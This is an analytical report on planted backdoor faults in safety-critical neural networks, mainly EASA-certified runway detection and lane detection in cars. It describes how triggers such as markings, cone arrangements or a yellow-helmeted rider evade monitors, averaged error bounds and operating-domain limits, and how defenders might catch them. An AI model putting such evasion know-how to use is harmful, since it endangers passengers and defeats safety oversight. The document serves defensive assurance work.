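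An important exception arises when the saboteur planted the fault by doctoring pictures and the applicant has the training data, because the applicant then already has pictures that contain the trigger. In the earlier example of 100 doctored pictures among 52,000, STRIP would flag about 99 of the doctored pictures and 519 of the others if its published error rates carried over. A reviewer would then have about 618 pictures to examine, of which 16% would be doctored, compared with 0.2% in a random sample. Screening the training data would not help if the fault came in a supplier's weights or if the attacker had tampered with the random numbers used in training.

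Whenever the applicant uses it, STRIP relies on the trigger dominating the network's answer almost regardless of what else is in the picture. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that some planted faults don't behave this way, and later researchers have described others that STRIP detects poorly. A saboteur who expects the test can also prepare for it. Gao and colleagues designed the method for networks that sort pictures into classes. A network that reports the position of a runway gives coordinates, so the applicant would need another way to measure how much its answers vary.

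Running STRIP during flight would be closer to its original purpose. If the camera takes ten pictures a second during a one-minute approach, a 1% false alarm rate would produce about six false alarms per landing. Blending each picture with 100 others would also require 60,000 extra runs of the network. The system could ignore isolated alarms, since a marking on the ground would stay in view for many pictures, but successive pictures look alike, so false alarms may also come in groups.

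STRIP may be most useful for investigating a suspicious landing. Investigators could run it on the 600 recorded pictures. If it raised an alarm on nearly every picture that showed a certain patch of ground, and on few of the others, they would have strong evidence of a trigger. They could then search the training data for the same marking.

### Why the error estimates are averages

Under means of compliance SA-01-8, the applicant estimates how often the network will fail in service. In one method EASA describes, the applicant first measures the in-sample error, E_in, which is the error on data used in development. It then works out the generalisation gap, which is the difference between E_in and the error on new data. Adding the two gives the out-of-sample error, E_out, which the applicant can use in its safety assessment.

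EASA lets applicants estimate the gap either from the complexity of the model or by evaluating the model on separate data. A simple version of the second method uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. If a network has an error rate of E_test on n independent test pictures, then with 95% confidence:

E_out ≤ E_test + √(ln 20 ÷ 2n)

Suppose the runway finder gets 0.11% of ten million test pictures wrong. The square root comes to about 0.04%, so the applicant can claim an error rate of at most 0.15%. (Real pictures from the same landing are not independent, so the margin should be larger.)

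As with the rule of three, a planted fault hardly affects the result. Let q be the share of pictures in the ODD that contain the trigger. The true error rate is then a weighted average of the errors on ordinary pictures and on triggered ones:

E_out = (1 − q) × E_ordinary + q × E_triggered

If one picture in a billion contains the trigger and the network gets all of those wrong, the true error rate rises from 0.11% to 0.1100001%. The claim of at most 0.15% remains correct, but E_triggered is 100%, and no term in the applicant's calculation shows it separately.

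EASA warns that these errors are "quantities on average" and that the applicant should take this into account. It also says the bounds hold for "almost all data sets" and on average over all inputs. Failures on the rare inputs that contain a trigger barely change the average. A data set that a saboteur has doctored was also not drawn at random, so the usual reason for expecting it to be among "almost all" no longer applies. Evaluating the network on clean, separate data fixes this second problem but not the first.

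EASA's guidance is to look for parts of the ODD where error rates are unusually high and add protection or restrictions there. This works well for accidental weaknesses. If the runway finder does badly at dusk, the applicant can measure how badly and, if necessary, forbid its use at that time. But the applicant can't do the same for a marking it has never seen.

The guidance on uncertainty has a similar gap. EASA asks applicants to sort sources of uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as training data that does not cover the whole ODD, and adding suitable data can reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise or careless labels. A planted fault doesn't fit well into either category as EASA describes them for machine learning. The training data contains many examples of the marking, so the fault does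 not come from a lack of data, and the false labels were deliberate rather than random.

The safety assessment can still give a sound estimate of how bad the effect of a planted fault would be, even though its estimate of how often that effect occurs is unreliable. EASA asks the applicant to list the ways the component can fail and how each could be detected. For the runway finder, the list would include failing to detect the runway and reporting it in the wrong place. The saboteur's fault produces the second of these, so an engineer who has worked out what happens when the network reports the wrong position, even if they never considered sabotage, has already analysed its effect.

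### The cap on criticality

The Concept Paper's most effective limit on planted faults may be that EASA will initially refuse applications in which a learned component includes anything at development assurance level A or B. Aviation engineers assign these levels to each piece of software or hardware according to how serious a failure could be, with A the most critical. EASA introduced the limit for other reasons, explaining that it has little experience of the guidance in operation and that some means of compliance for the highest levels do not yet exist.

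The table shows how this applies to large aeroplanes. The effects and probability limits come from AMC 25.1309, EASA's guidance on system safety, and the last column comes from the Concept Paper.

| Level | Worst expected effect of a failure | Limit on average probability per flight hour | Initially open to learned components |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | No |
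| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million | No |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | Yes, if trained on labelled examples |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |

The probability limits are also averages, so a planted fault could satisfy them on paper. The cap depends instead on the effect of a failure. If the runway finder is at level C, the aircraft's designers have had to show that the crew can normally handle a wrong position, and that remains true if a saboteur caused the error.

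Suppose an attacker triggers the fault during 50 landings. If the crew fails to recover from one wrong position in 10,000, the chance of at least one accident is about 0.5%. If the network were flying the aircraft and half of its errors led to an accident, the chance would be practically 100%. These figures are invented, but few other measures in the three documents could reduce the risk from an unknown trigger as much as keeping the crew in control.

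EASA calls a learned component a "constituent", which can include conventional software that prepares the network's input or processes its output. To prevent one way of avoiding the cap, EASA does not let applicants give any item in a constituent a lower level on account of the other items. Applicants may still give different levels to different constituents of the same system. For air traffic management, the cap is stricter and excludes the two highest of the four software levels.

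The cap has weaknesses against a deliberate attacker. When designers judge a failure to be only "major", they assume that the crew can cope. An attacker could wait for a night with poor visibility, or affect many aircraft at the same airport within an hour, so that controllers and crews have to handle all the failures at once. The safety assessment of a single aircraft may not cover this.

Long periods of good service could also make the crew less alert. EASA expects people to rely on AI systems more as the systems become more dependable, and warns that this reliance makes human error more likely when a system fails. This effect makes a planted fault more dangerous, since the fault can stay inactive for years while the crew learns to trust the display.

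EASA intends to revisit the cap once it has gained experience with machine learning. Experience is a fair reason to relax it as far as accidental faults are concerned. But a million uneventful landings would be very weak evidence that a network had no planted fault, for the same reason that a million clean tests would be. If EASA opened levels A and B mainly because earlier systems had performed well, it would remove the strongest protection against sabotage based on evidence that has little to do with sabotage. Better evidence would be a record of how applicants had met IS-01 to IS-03, including how often their security measures caught attempts by hired testers.

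### Continuous safety assessment

EASA expects companies to keep checking the assumptions behind an approval after they receive it. The applicant decides which data the system must record (objective SA-02) and sets metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods (SA-03). Provision ORG-03 requires the organisation to use the data in a continuing safety assessment and to resolve any problems it finds. The thresholds play much the same role as safety performance indicators in UL 4600.

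The evaluation period affects how well this works against an attack. Suppose the company checks the runway finder once a month against its claimed limit of 0.15%. An attacker paints the marking beside a runway that receives one in 2,000 of the fleet's landings. If the marking stays there all month, the fleet's error rate rises from 0.11% to about 0.16%, just over the limit. If someone removes it after a day, the monthly rate is 0.112%, well within the limit, even though the network was wrong on every approach to that runway that day. As with the count of disagreements at a single junction, the company could detect the attack by calculating a separate rate for each runway and each day, if it had a reliable way to tell where the runway really was.

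Much of SA-02 and SA-03 concerns gradual change. EASA wants companies to look for trends that erode safety margins and for shifts in the aircraft's operating conditions. A camera that slowly gets dirty would produce such a trend, but a planted fault goes from no effect to full effect between one landing and the next. EASA also asks for data on near misses and for the ability to find root causes, and these are more likely to help with planted faults.

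Existing airworthiness rules allow a strong response once someone has recognised the danger. Manufacturers must investigate and report potentially unsafe conditions. If EASA decides that a condition is unsafe, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which legally obliges operators to take corrective action within a set time. Switching off one network across a whole fleet would stop the attack everywhere, including at airports where the attacker had not yet painted anything. As with cars, such action limits repeated harm much more than harm from the first event.

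Investigators would also need these recordings. EASA lists support for accident and incident investigation as one of the two purposes of recording data, and wants companies to protect the integrity of what they collect. For planted faults, the recordings need to include the pictures the network received. If the system stored only the runway position that the network reported, investigators would see the wrong position but have no way to find the marking that caused it.

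### From guidance to rules

EASA intended the Concept Paper to lead to formal rules. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* dates Issue 02 to 6 March 2024 and shows a consolidation phase, including the rulemaking, that lasts until 2027. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work, which is based on Issue 02, into a general framework, detailed guidance, and adaptations for the various areas of aviation.

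EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with means of compliance and guidance. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA has not yet published its responses.

It is not yet clear whether EASA will keep the note on page 132 in the new rules. Its summary of the proposal describes the purpose and scope but does not mention safety risk mitigation, and the final wording may change in response to the comments. Applicants who have relied on a monitor to cover security weaknesses should therefore check the draft specifications for an equivalent restriction. If EASA dropped it, they might be able to offer a backup instead of evidence about who had access to the training data.

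The proposal will have to deal with poisoning in some form. EASA wrote it in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act, which sets the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 15 in that section lists manipulation of training data and of pre-trained components among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate. Including pre-trained components is helpful because it covers faults in a supplier's weights. The Act does not apply the section's requirements directly to aircraft, but it obliges the European Commission to take them into account when making aviation rules.

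A second proposal will apply the general framework to each area of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* gives 2026 as the planned date, and AVweb's report describes the proposal as still to come. This stage could also affect Part-IS, because the terms of reference list Regulation 2023/203 among the rules that EASA intends to amend. The list omits Regulation 2022/1645, which covers the design organisations where a saboteur would be most likely to plant a fault, but EASA could still address these organisations through the rules on initial airworthiness, which are listed.

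The guidance is expanding to systems with less human supervision. In June 2026, EASA put a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper out for comment until 12 August. According to the announcement, *EASA releases latest issue of its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence for comment* (EASA, 2026), the new issue covers "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent, and adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A person can oversee and override the systems in Issue 02, and the argument for accepting a level C component often depends on that person. Without that person, designers would need another way to show that a wrong output does only limited harm.

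In its paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA says that AI systems may be sensitive to cyber threats, data quality and model updates, and presents all of them as challenges for assurance over the system's whole life. This grouping suggests that EASA does not regard security as a matter for specialists alone, although the paper does not change any requirement.

Industry is writing the detailed methods. EUROCAE, a European body that develops aviation standards, is working with its American counterpart SAE on a standard for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's working group page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027.

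The group is also drafting a separate report, *Assessment of Information Security concerns for the development of AI-based Systems in Aviation*, with the same target date. The title suggests that the report will analyse the problems before anyone sets requirements. The group took the same approach to machine learning as a whole, publishing a "statement of concerns" in 2020. The standard that followed from that statement is still unfinished six years later.

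## A runway-detection network: monitors and backup systems

EASA's Concept Paper applies its objectives to several example systems, including a visual landing system for small private aircraft. The system finds the runway with a camera and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the planned descent path. The Swiss company Daedalean developed it and studied it with EASA. Most of the technical detail comes from *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), the report of a joint project between Daedalean and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

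### From camera to cockpit

The camera takes six pictures a second. A first neural network looks for runways in each picture, and conventional software follows them from one picture to the next. Once the pilot has chosen a runway, the system crops the picture around it, resizes the crop to 128 by 128 pixels, and passes it to a second network. This network returns six numbers that describe how the runway looks from the aircraft, such as the position of the point where its edges would meet. Conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from these numbers and the runway's width, which it takes from a database. A filter then smooths the results. The pilot sees the deviation from the planned path, and an outline of the runway on top of the camera picture.

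The ODD is limited to paved runways with visible markings, in daylight, with visibility of at least 4 km and the sun more than 5° above the horizon. The system gives guidance from 2 nautical miles before the runway to 0.3 nautical miles (about 560 metres), where the pilot continues without it.

The system can miss a runway, report one that isn't there, or put a real one in the wrong place. On a test flight in Florida, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway. On another approach, it underestimated its distance and height because the database had the runway's width slightly wrong. EASA classifies the worst effect of a failure as "hazardous". On a large aeroplane, that would mean level B, which is above EASA's initial cap. The rules for small aircraft can assign a lower level to the same effect.

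Suppose the second network has the planted fault from the earlier runway example, and the marking on the ground shifts the reported runway 40 metres to the left. The marking would probably have to be several metres across, because in the resized picture of a 46-metre-wide runway, each pixel near the start of the runway covers roughly a metre of ground. The saboteur could also use something already there, such as an unusually coloured roof.

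The development process in EASA's example has some protection against this. Daedalean stores its data with checksums, several people label the pictures independently, and a separate group creates the test data. But for training on rented computers, the example relies partly on verification that "depends on the output of the training, but not the process", and a planted fault can pass that kind of check.

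### Checking the input

Under means of compliance MOC SA-01-3, EASA expects applicants to detect input from outside the ODD and keep the aircraft safe when it occurs. Daedalean's system uses a rough position from satellite and inertial navigation to check that the aircraft is where it should be for an approach. It also measures image qualities such as brightness, contrast and sharpness.

These checks don't require anyone to know the trigger, but they are unlikely to catch it. An attacker can choose a normal approach on a clear afternoon as the trigger, and that passes every check.

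Nobody can fully define the limits of the ODD for pictures as a list of ranges, so EASA suggests an out-of-distribution detector, which flags input that differs too much from the training data. In the landing example, the system disables its output when it detects such a picture or when its uncertainty is high. This looks more promising, since the detector might flag a strange marking that nobody had specified in advance. But if the saboteur planted the fault by doctoring training pictures, the marking is in the training data, and the detector may have learned to treat it as normal.

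Daedalean's measure of uncertainty has a similar weakness. The system runs four versions of the second network, which differ only in the random numbers they started from, and treats disagreement between them as a sign of an unfamiliar picture. Each version also estimates its own uncertainty. As with the sign reader, networks trained on the same doctored pictures could all be wrong while reporting low uncertainty. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that developers must justify the assumption that the versions don't fail in the same way. Researchers are still developing uncertainty estimates for landing systems, for example in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025).

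The Florida flights provide no evidence about the out-of-distribution detector, because Daedalean had not finished it and flew with it switched off. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how well such monitors work on a similar task. They trained a small network to find runways in synthetic pictures and tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 other runways, with three monitors:

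- The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and orientation with the permitted ranges.
- The out-of-distribution monitor measured brightness, colour saturation, entropy and the amount of edges in the picture, and rejected extreme values.
- The model monitor recorded values inside the network when it found runways correctly in the training pictures, and rejected new pictures that produced values outside those ranges.

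Without monitors, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the pictures, by a strict standard of accuracy. The three monitors together caught about half of these errors, but they also rejected many pictures that the network had handled correctly, equal to 31.1% of the whole test set. Among the pictures the monitors accepted, the error rate was still 17.7%. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these reject too many pictures for use in safety-critical systems. They chose simple methods to illustrate a way of classifying monitors, so better detectors may achieve more.

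The out-of-distribution monitor did well on deliberately degraded images and rejected every image with the heaviest artificial noise. But noise changes the whole image, while a marking that covers a few pixels hardly changes the brightness or the number of edges.

Dario and colleagues did not test planted faults. They class adversarial attacks as errors on input that resembles the training data, and only the model monitor is meant to catch such errors. The monitor could detect a planted fault if the trigger produced unusual values inside the network. However, it learns what is normal from training pictures on which the network's answer matches the label. On a doctored picture, the sabotaged network's answer matches the false label, so the monitor would count it as correct. Developers could avoid this by using pictures from a separate, trusted source to set up the monitor.

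### Checking the output

A monitor can also check the network's position without using the image, by comparing it with a position from another source, such as satellite navigation. This check doesn't require knowing what triggers the fault, because it depends only on how far apart the two positions are.

Suppose the reference position is wrong by at most e metres, and the monitor disconnects the network when the two positions differ by more than T metres. The network's distance from the true position can't exceed its distance from the reference plus the reference's distance from the truth. While the network stays connected, its error is therefore at most:

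d = T + e

If the reference is perfect, d equals the threshold T. The limit is the same whether the error comes from fog, a software mistake or sabotage, as long as the monitor works and the reference stays within its stated accuracy.

If the network's ordinary error is up to 3 metres, it can differ from the reference by up to 3 + e metres when nothing is wrong. A lower threshold would cause false alarms, so the table sets T to 3 + e metres. The last two columns show where the aircraft would touch down if nobody corrected the error. The runway widths come from the Florida tests, the 10-metre GPS error is the one Balduzzi and colleagues assumed, and the other figures are invented.

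| Error of the reference (e) | Monitor disconnects at (T) | Largest undetected error (d) | On a 46 m wide runway | On a 23 m wide runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 m | 5 m | 7 m | 16 m inside the edge | 4.5 m inside the edge |
| Up to 10 m | 13 m | 23 m | On the edge | 11.5 m outside the edge |
| No reference | Never | No limit | Anywhere | Anywhere |

With the better reference, the 40-metre shift exceeds the threshold as soon as it appears. A saboteur who knew the threshold could plant a smaller shift that the monitor would miss, but only one of 7 metres or less.

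A monitor might wait for two seconds of disagreement before it acts, to avoid reacting to a single bad reading. The reported position could be wrong by any amount during those two seconds, but an aircraft travelling at 65 knots and 5° off course would drift only about 6 metres sideways.

The comparison also helps when an attacker decides how often a planted fault occurs. To get a larger error past the monitor, the attacker needs the reference to fail at the same time. If the reference exceeds its stated error without warning on one landing in 100,000, the chance that this happens during at least one of 50 attacked landings is about 0.05%. Engineers can estimate a navigation system's failure rate from ordinary data, but not how often the trigger will appear. The calculation no longer holds if the attacker can also interfere with the reference, for example by transmitting false satellite signals.

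In EASA's example, the system can already compare its output with GPS and with the radio-based instrument landing system, where available, but it uses the comparison only to decide which data to record. The conditions for disabling the output are out-of-distribution input and high uncertainty, both of which a saboteur may be able to influence through the training. The comparison would limit a planted fault if it could disable the output, but here it only helps investigators afterwards. The design already includes functions for receiving GPS data and for deciding whether to enable the output, so connecting the two looks feasible. The example doesn't call for this as safety risk mitigation because it assumes that the applicant can fully meet the other objectives.

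Aviation engineers know this arrangement as runtime assurance. ASTM F3269, an industry standard practice, describes it for aircraft functions too complex to verify fully. A simpler monitor checks the complex function and switches to a backup when the function crosses a set limit. Engineers can then concentrate their strictest checks on the monitor and the backup, which conventional methods can verify. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, assesses runtime assurance as a way to reduce the risks of machine learning and recommends more research on real-time monitoring.

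### When there is no independent reference

One purpose of Daedalean's system is to help pilots land when satellite navigation fails or is jammed. The monitor then loses its reference just when the pilot most needs the network. In an interview with Scerri, Daedalean's Bas Gouverneur described a 70-nautical-mile flight without any satellite signal that ended with optical landing guidance. The planned use also assumes that the runway has no instrument landing system, so the pilot can't rely on one as a second source.

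Inertial sensors, which measure the aircraft's own motion, could fill part of the gap. Their position estimate drifts over time, but they can show that an aircraft did not move 40 metres sideways in a sixth of a second. This would catch a sudden shift, but not one that was present from the first picture of the runway or one that the saboteur had trained the network to increase slowly during the approach.

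Another approach is to prove a limit on the error of the network itself. *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) presents networks that estimate an aircraft's position with certifiable error bounds. The method uses a geometric model of how the camera image changes with the aircraft's position. If the proof applies to the weights the supplier delivers, it holds no matter who trained them. But it can only cover images that the geometric model describes, and a model of an ordinary runway would not include the saboteur's marking.

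### When the safe limit is too narrow

In the second row of the table, the monitor works as designed but still lets through too large an error. On the narrower runway, the aircraft leaves the paved surface if it is more than 11.5 metres from the centreline, and the reference alone may be wrong by 10 metres.

The margin for error in height is even smaller, because the system gives guidance down to 100 feet (about 30 metres) above the ground. If a 23-metre error made the aircraft seem higher than it was, a pilot who trusted the display could be only 7 metres up. Lowering the threshold would reduce this error but would also disconnect a healthy network more often. A more accurate reference, such as a radar altimeter for height, would reduce both problems. Engineers could also limit the network's use to heights at which the aircraft can still recover from an error of d.

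### When there is no safe fallback

Disconnecting the network replaces wrong guidance with no guidance, which is safer only if someone or something else can fly the aircraft. In EASA's example, a pilot flying in daylight can see the runway and either land by eye or climb away. At 65 knots, the aircraft is nearly two minutes from the runway when guidance begins and about 17 seconds from it when guidance ends. That should be enough time for an attentive pilot to respond.

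Balduzzi and colleagues also consider a fully autonomous aircraft, in which the network's output goes to the autopilot and nobody on board can take over. A monitor would then need a conventional system that could complete the landing or divert the aircraft, and there might not be one if satellite navigation had already failed. EASA notes that connecting the system to an autopilot would require designers to consider more severe failures.

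An attacker could also use the monitor to cause a shutdown. If a marking made the network report an absurd position, the monitor would shut the network down, and every approaching aircraft that used the same network would lose its guidance. A pilot in good weather could cope with this, but for an autonomous aircraft low on fuel, the shutdown could lead to an accident.

### The pilot's own check

The pilot doesn't need to know the trigger either, and Daedalean's display makes a wrong position relatively easy to see. The outline on the screen comes from the same six numbers as the aircraft's position, so a planted fault in the second network can't shift the position without also shifting the outline. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that if the outline fits the runway in the picture, the calculated position must be right, as long as the database has the correct runway data.

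The 40-metre error would move the outline sideways by 87% of the width of a 46-metre-wide runway. This proportion stays the same throughout the approach because the runway and the error grow at the same rate on the screen. A 7-metre error would move the outline by 15% of the runway's width. A busy pilot could easily overlook that, but the aircraft would still land on the runway.

The outline is less helpful if the fault is in the first network, which selects the part of the picture that the second one examines. A saboteur could train the first network to select a parallel taxiway when the trigger is present, and the second might then draw an outline that fits the taxiway perfectly. A pilot who checked only the fit would see nothing wrong, but a comparison with satellite navigation and the runway's coordinates would reveal the error if the taxiway was more than d metres from the runway.

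## Driving perception with physical triggers: restricting the operating conditions

A pilot can look out of the window and see that a runway display is wrong, but a driverless car has nobody on board to make that check, so developers often protect it by limiting where and when it drives. This works if the car's weaknesses appear only in certain conditions. But most researchers who plant faults in driving networks choose triggers that could appear on any road, such as a sticker, traffic cones, mud or a delivery rider.

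### From a sticker to traffic cones

Gu and colleagues trained a sign-recognition network on 8,612 pictures of American roads. A clean version classified 90.0% of ordinary signs correctly, and a version with a backdoor triggered by a yellow square classified 89.3% correctly. The backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limit signs. A clean network still classified 82% of signs with the square correctly, so the square alone does little harm.

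These averages hide a drop in accuracy on ordinary speed limit signs, from 88.3% for the clean network to 82.9% for the sabotaged one and 76.3% for another sabotaged version whose trigger was a picture of a bomb. A buyer with a clean network for comparison might have noticed, but a buyer who pays someone else to do the training usually doesn't have one.

The researchers added the squares to the test pictures digitally. They tested a real object only once, by photographing a stop sign near their office with a Post-it note on it. The network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

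Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used two traffic cones as the trigger, arranged in a way they could not find in common driving datasets. They sabotaged four lane-detection networks of different designs and tested each on 50 ordinary pictures and on the same 50 with the cones added. They measured the angle between the direction the car should take and the direction implied by the detected lanes. On ordinary pictures, the sabotaged networks' average error was 0.5° to 2.7°, about the same as that of unsabotaged networks. With the cones in view, it rose to between 18.5° and 25.7°, while the unsabotaged networks' average error was at most 3.1°. A car travelling at 50 km/h and 23° off course moves about 5.4 metres sideways every second, more than the width of a lane.

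Han and colleagues also claim a success rate of about 96%, although they consider the angle a better measure for lane detection. In another version of the attack, the doctored training pictures looked normal and had correct labels, so a reviewer who checked the pictures against their labels would find nothing wrong. The average error with the cones in this version was between 21.3° and 34.9°.

The researchers then placed real cones in a parking area and on a road, and tested the attack on a small unmanned vehicle and a Baidu Apollo development car. The unmanned vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn and drove into roadside trees. These runs show that the attack can work on a moving vehicle, but not how often it does.

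### Results from 2024 to 2026

A trigger that depends on an exact shape can fail when the car sees it from a different angle. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a fault that responds to mud or dirt in many shapes, on the road or on the camera lens. The drawback for an attacker is that ordinary mud could trigger the fault during testing and reveal it.

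Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, therefore made their triggers distinct from ordinary mud and cones. Some of them work for the Chinese carmaker Changan. They tested the lane-detection network LaneATT on CULane, a large set of mainly urban driving pictures. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 75.01% before the sabotage and 74.20% afterwards. With mud digitally added to the pictures, the attack succeeded 76.41% of the time on average across three effects, which were making lanes vanish, shifting them and rotating them. On a set of simpler motorway pictures, the average was 90.84%.

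The researchers also photographed real cones at four closed road sites, by day and by night. On 100 of these photographs, the success rate for shifting the detected lanes was 57%, compared with 74% for the same effect with digital mud. The rate is based on how many points along the detected lane lines fall within 20 pixels of the attacker's target positions, so it does not directly show how often a car would leave its lane. Retraining the network on clean pictures reduced the digital mud rate only from 74% to 64%.

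Some newer driving systems predict how a scene will develop before they plan a path. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) sabotaged VaViM, a video world model that makes this prediction. The trigger is an oncoming delivery rider in a yellow helmet. When the rider appears, the model predicts that the road will be empty a moment later, and a separate network, which they left unaltered, plans a path as if the rider had gone.

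In 86.2% of test sequences with the rider, the sabotaged model erased the rider and the planner failed to slow down or give way. With an unsabotaged model, both errors occurred in 12.5%. On ordinary sequences, the sabotaged system's planned paths were slightly closer to the human driver's than the unsabotaged system's (error score of 33.8 compared with 37.2). Shuai and colleagues edited the rider into recorded pictures and did not let the system drive, so the tests don't show how many of these plans would have ended in a collision.

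This fault would be easier to find than the stop-sign one. A rider in blue set it off in 24.6% of sequences, and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%, so testers who examined results for cyclists separately might notice a problem even without the helmet meant to trigger it. In the doctored training clips, the rider also disappears between one picture and the next, which a program that follows objects through each clip could flag.

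Other researchers have reported high success rates with different kinds of model. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses graffiti and text to trigger faults in driving models that combine images with language. The average success rate was 86.67% on the smaller of two models and 90.00% on the larger, and the average false activation rate was at most 0.19%. *CIS-BA* (2025) reports success rates above 95% on object detectors, even when several triggers are used. *DETOUR* (2026) uses a mug as the trigger for an object detector, though the detector was not designed specifically for driving.

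Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, is vulnerable too. In *MOBA* (2025), the attacker puts the trigger on their own car, and nearby cars running the sabotaged network fail to detect the attacker's car accurately. The attacker doesn't have to leave anything at the roadside, so they can choose which car to approach.

### How the documents use restriction

All three documents allow developers to make up for a weak component by narrowing its operating conditions. EASA explains the method in most detail. It distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of the learned component. An applicant can give the component a narrower range of conditions than the system, for instance by requiring better weather, so that the component works only where its performance meets the requirements. The applicant can refine the ODD repeatedly until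 performance is good enough. Experts then review whether the conditions are correct and complete.

ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on refining the definition of the input space, which is the range of inputs the component has to handle. The next clause covers restricting how often output insufficiencies occur. Hawkins also refines the input space and the safety requirements repeatedly in a worked example published by BSI, the British standards body. UL 4600 lets developers exclude a condition but, as its snow example shows, they must still argue that the vehicle will be safe enough if the condition occurs anyway.

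For accidental weaknesses, restriction can be very effective. The table shows invented results for a lane-detection network.

| Condition | Share of driving | Error rate | Contribution to overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 80% | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| Rain | 15% | 0.4% | 0.06% |
| Snow | 5% | 6% | 0.30% |
| All driving | 100% | | 0.44% |

If the developer excludes snow, the error rate falls to 0.14 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.15%. Excluding this twentieth of the driving removes about two thirds of the errors. The developer needs to measure that the network does badly in snow, but doesn't need to understand why.

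The same approach can work for objects. In an introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, UL gives the example of an animal on the road that a network fails to detect or misclassifies. Testers can collect pictures of deer in different lighting and measure how often the network misses them. If the network misses too many at night, the developer can keep the car off unfenced forest roads after dark.

### Why the trigger can remain inside the limits

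If the lane-detection network in the table also has a planted fault, excluding snow may not protect against it, because the attacker can put out the cones on a dry day. The fault adds almost nothing to any of the measured error rates, so the table gives the developer no reason to exclude the conditions in which the attack will happen.

Restricting a car to good weather could even help the attacker slightly. When Liao and colleagues digitally added rain, blur or obstructions to their 100 photographs, the attack's success rate fell from 57% to between 45% and 49%. Excluding such conditions would leave the car operating where the trigger worked best. The test was small and the bad weather was simulated, but it makes sense that conditions that hide lane markings from a camera can also hide a trigger.

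The developer could try to exclude the trigger itself, but would first have to know what it was. Excluding every object that might be a trigger would leave very little public road, since excluding cyclists alone would rule out most city streets. Excluding roadworks would not exclude every cone, because two cones can be left beside a lane where there are no roadworks.

Part of the difficulty is that an ODD describes ranges and categories, while a trigger can be one particular combination within them. Experts reviewing the list of conditions might well ask whether it covers traffic cones, but they would have no reason to ask about one unusual arrangement of two cones, which is why an attacker would choose it.

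The ODD also guides what training data is collected, so a narrow ODD could keep out a few doctored pictures. If the car will never drive in snow, the developer can delete every snowy picture, including any that a saboteur has altered. But a doctored picture of cones on a dry road meets the data requirements as well as an unaltered one.

Expanding the ODD can activate a planted fault without any further action by the attacker. Suppose developers train and test a car in a city where nobody wears a yellow helmet, then launch it in another where a delivery company gives one to every rider. If the network has the fault from BadDreamer, ordinary riders will set it off. Test drives in the new city would probably reveal the fault within days, because the trigger would be common there. A developer who expanded the service based only on its record in the old city would not learn about the fault until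 customers encountered it.

Restricting the operating conditions becomes much more useful once investigators know the trigger. After an attack triggered by cones, the developer could keep the fleet away from roadworks while engineers replaced the network. The car would need a map or a separate detector to identify roadworks, since the sabotaged network might not report the cones reliably.

### Closed sites and the chance of activation

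A port, quarry or factory can control which objects come near its vehicles. Guards can turn away a delivery rider in a yellow helmet, and staff can remove objects that don't belong there. This protection works even if nobody knows what the trigger is, as long as it comes from outside the site.

Restricting the operating conditions is especially useful when the attacker was not targeting the site. If a saboteur doctored a public dataset to attack cars on city streets, a network trained on it and used in a port's lorries might contain the fault but never encounter the trigger. An attacker targeting the port could choose a trigger already there, such as mud, cones or a worker's jacket, or persuade an employee to bring one in.

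The site's objects are also a limited set, so engineers could test them. They could take pictures of the site, add one object at a time beside the lane, and check whether the detected lane moves. They would not need to label the results, because an object beside a lane should not change where the lane is. If the site has 200 kinds of object, there are 19,900 possible pairs of different kinds. Testing each pair in ten arrangements would take 199,000 pictures, which a simulator could produce. Groups of three would be harder to test, because there are about 1.3 million combinations even with only one arrangement each.

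These tests might find a fault that responds to cones, though they could miss the exact arrangement that triggers it. They would not find a fault that responds to something other than an object, such as a faint pattern across the whole picture. But an attacker would need a way to get such a pattern into the camera's view or the image data.

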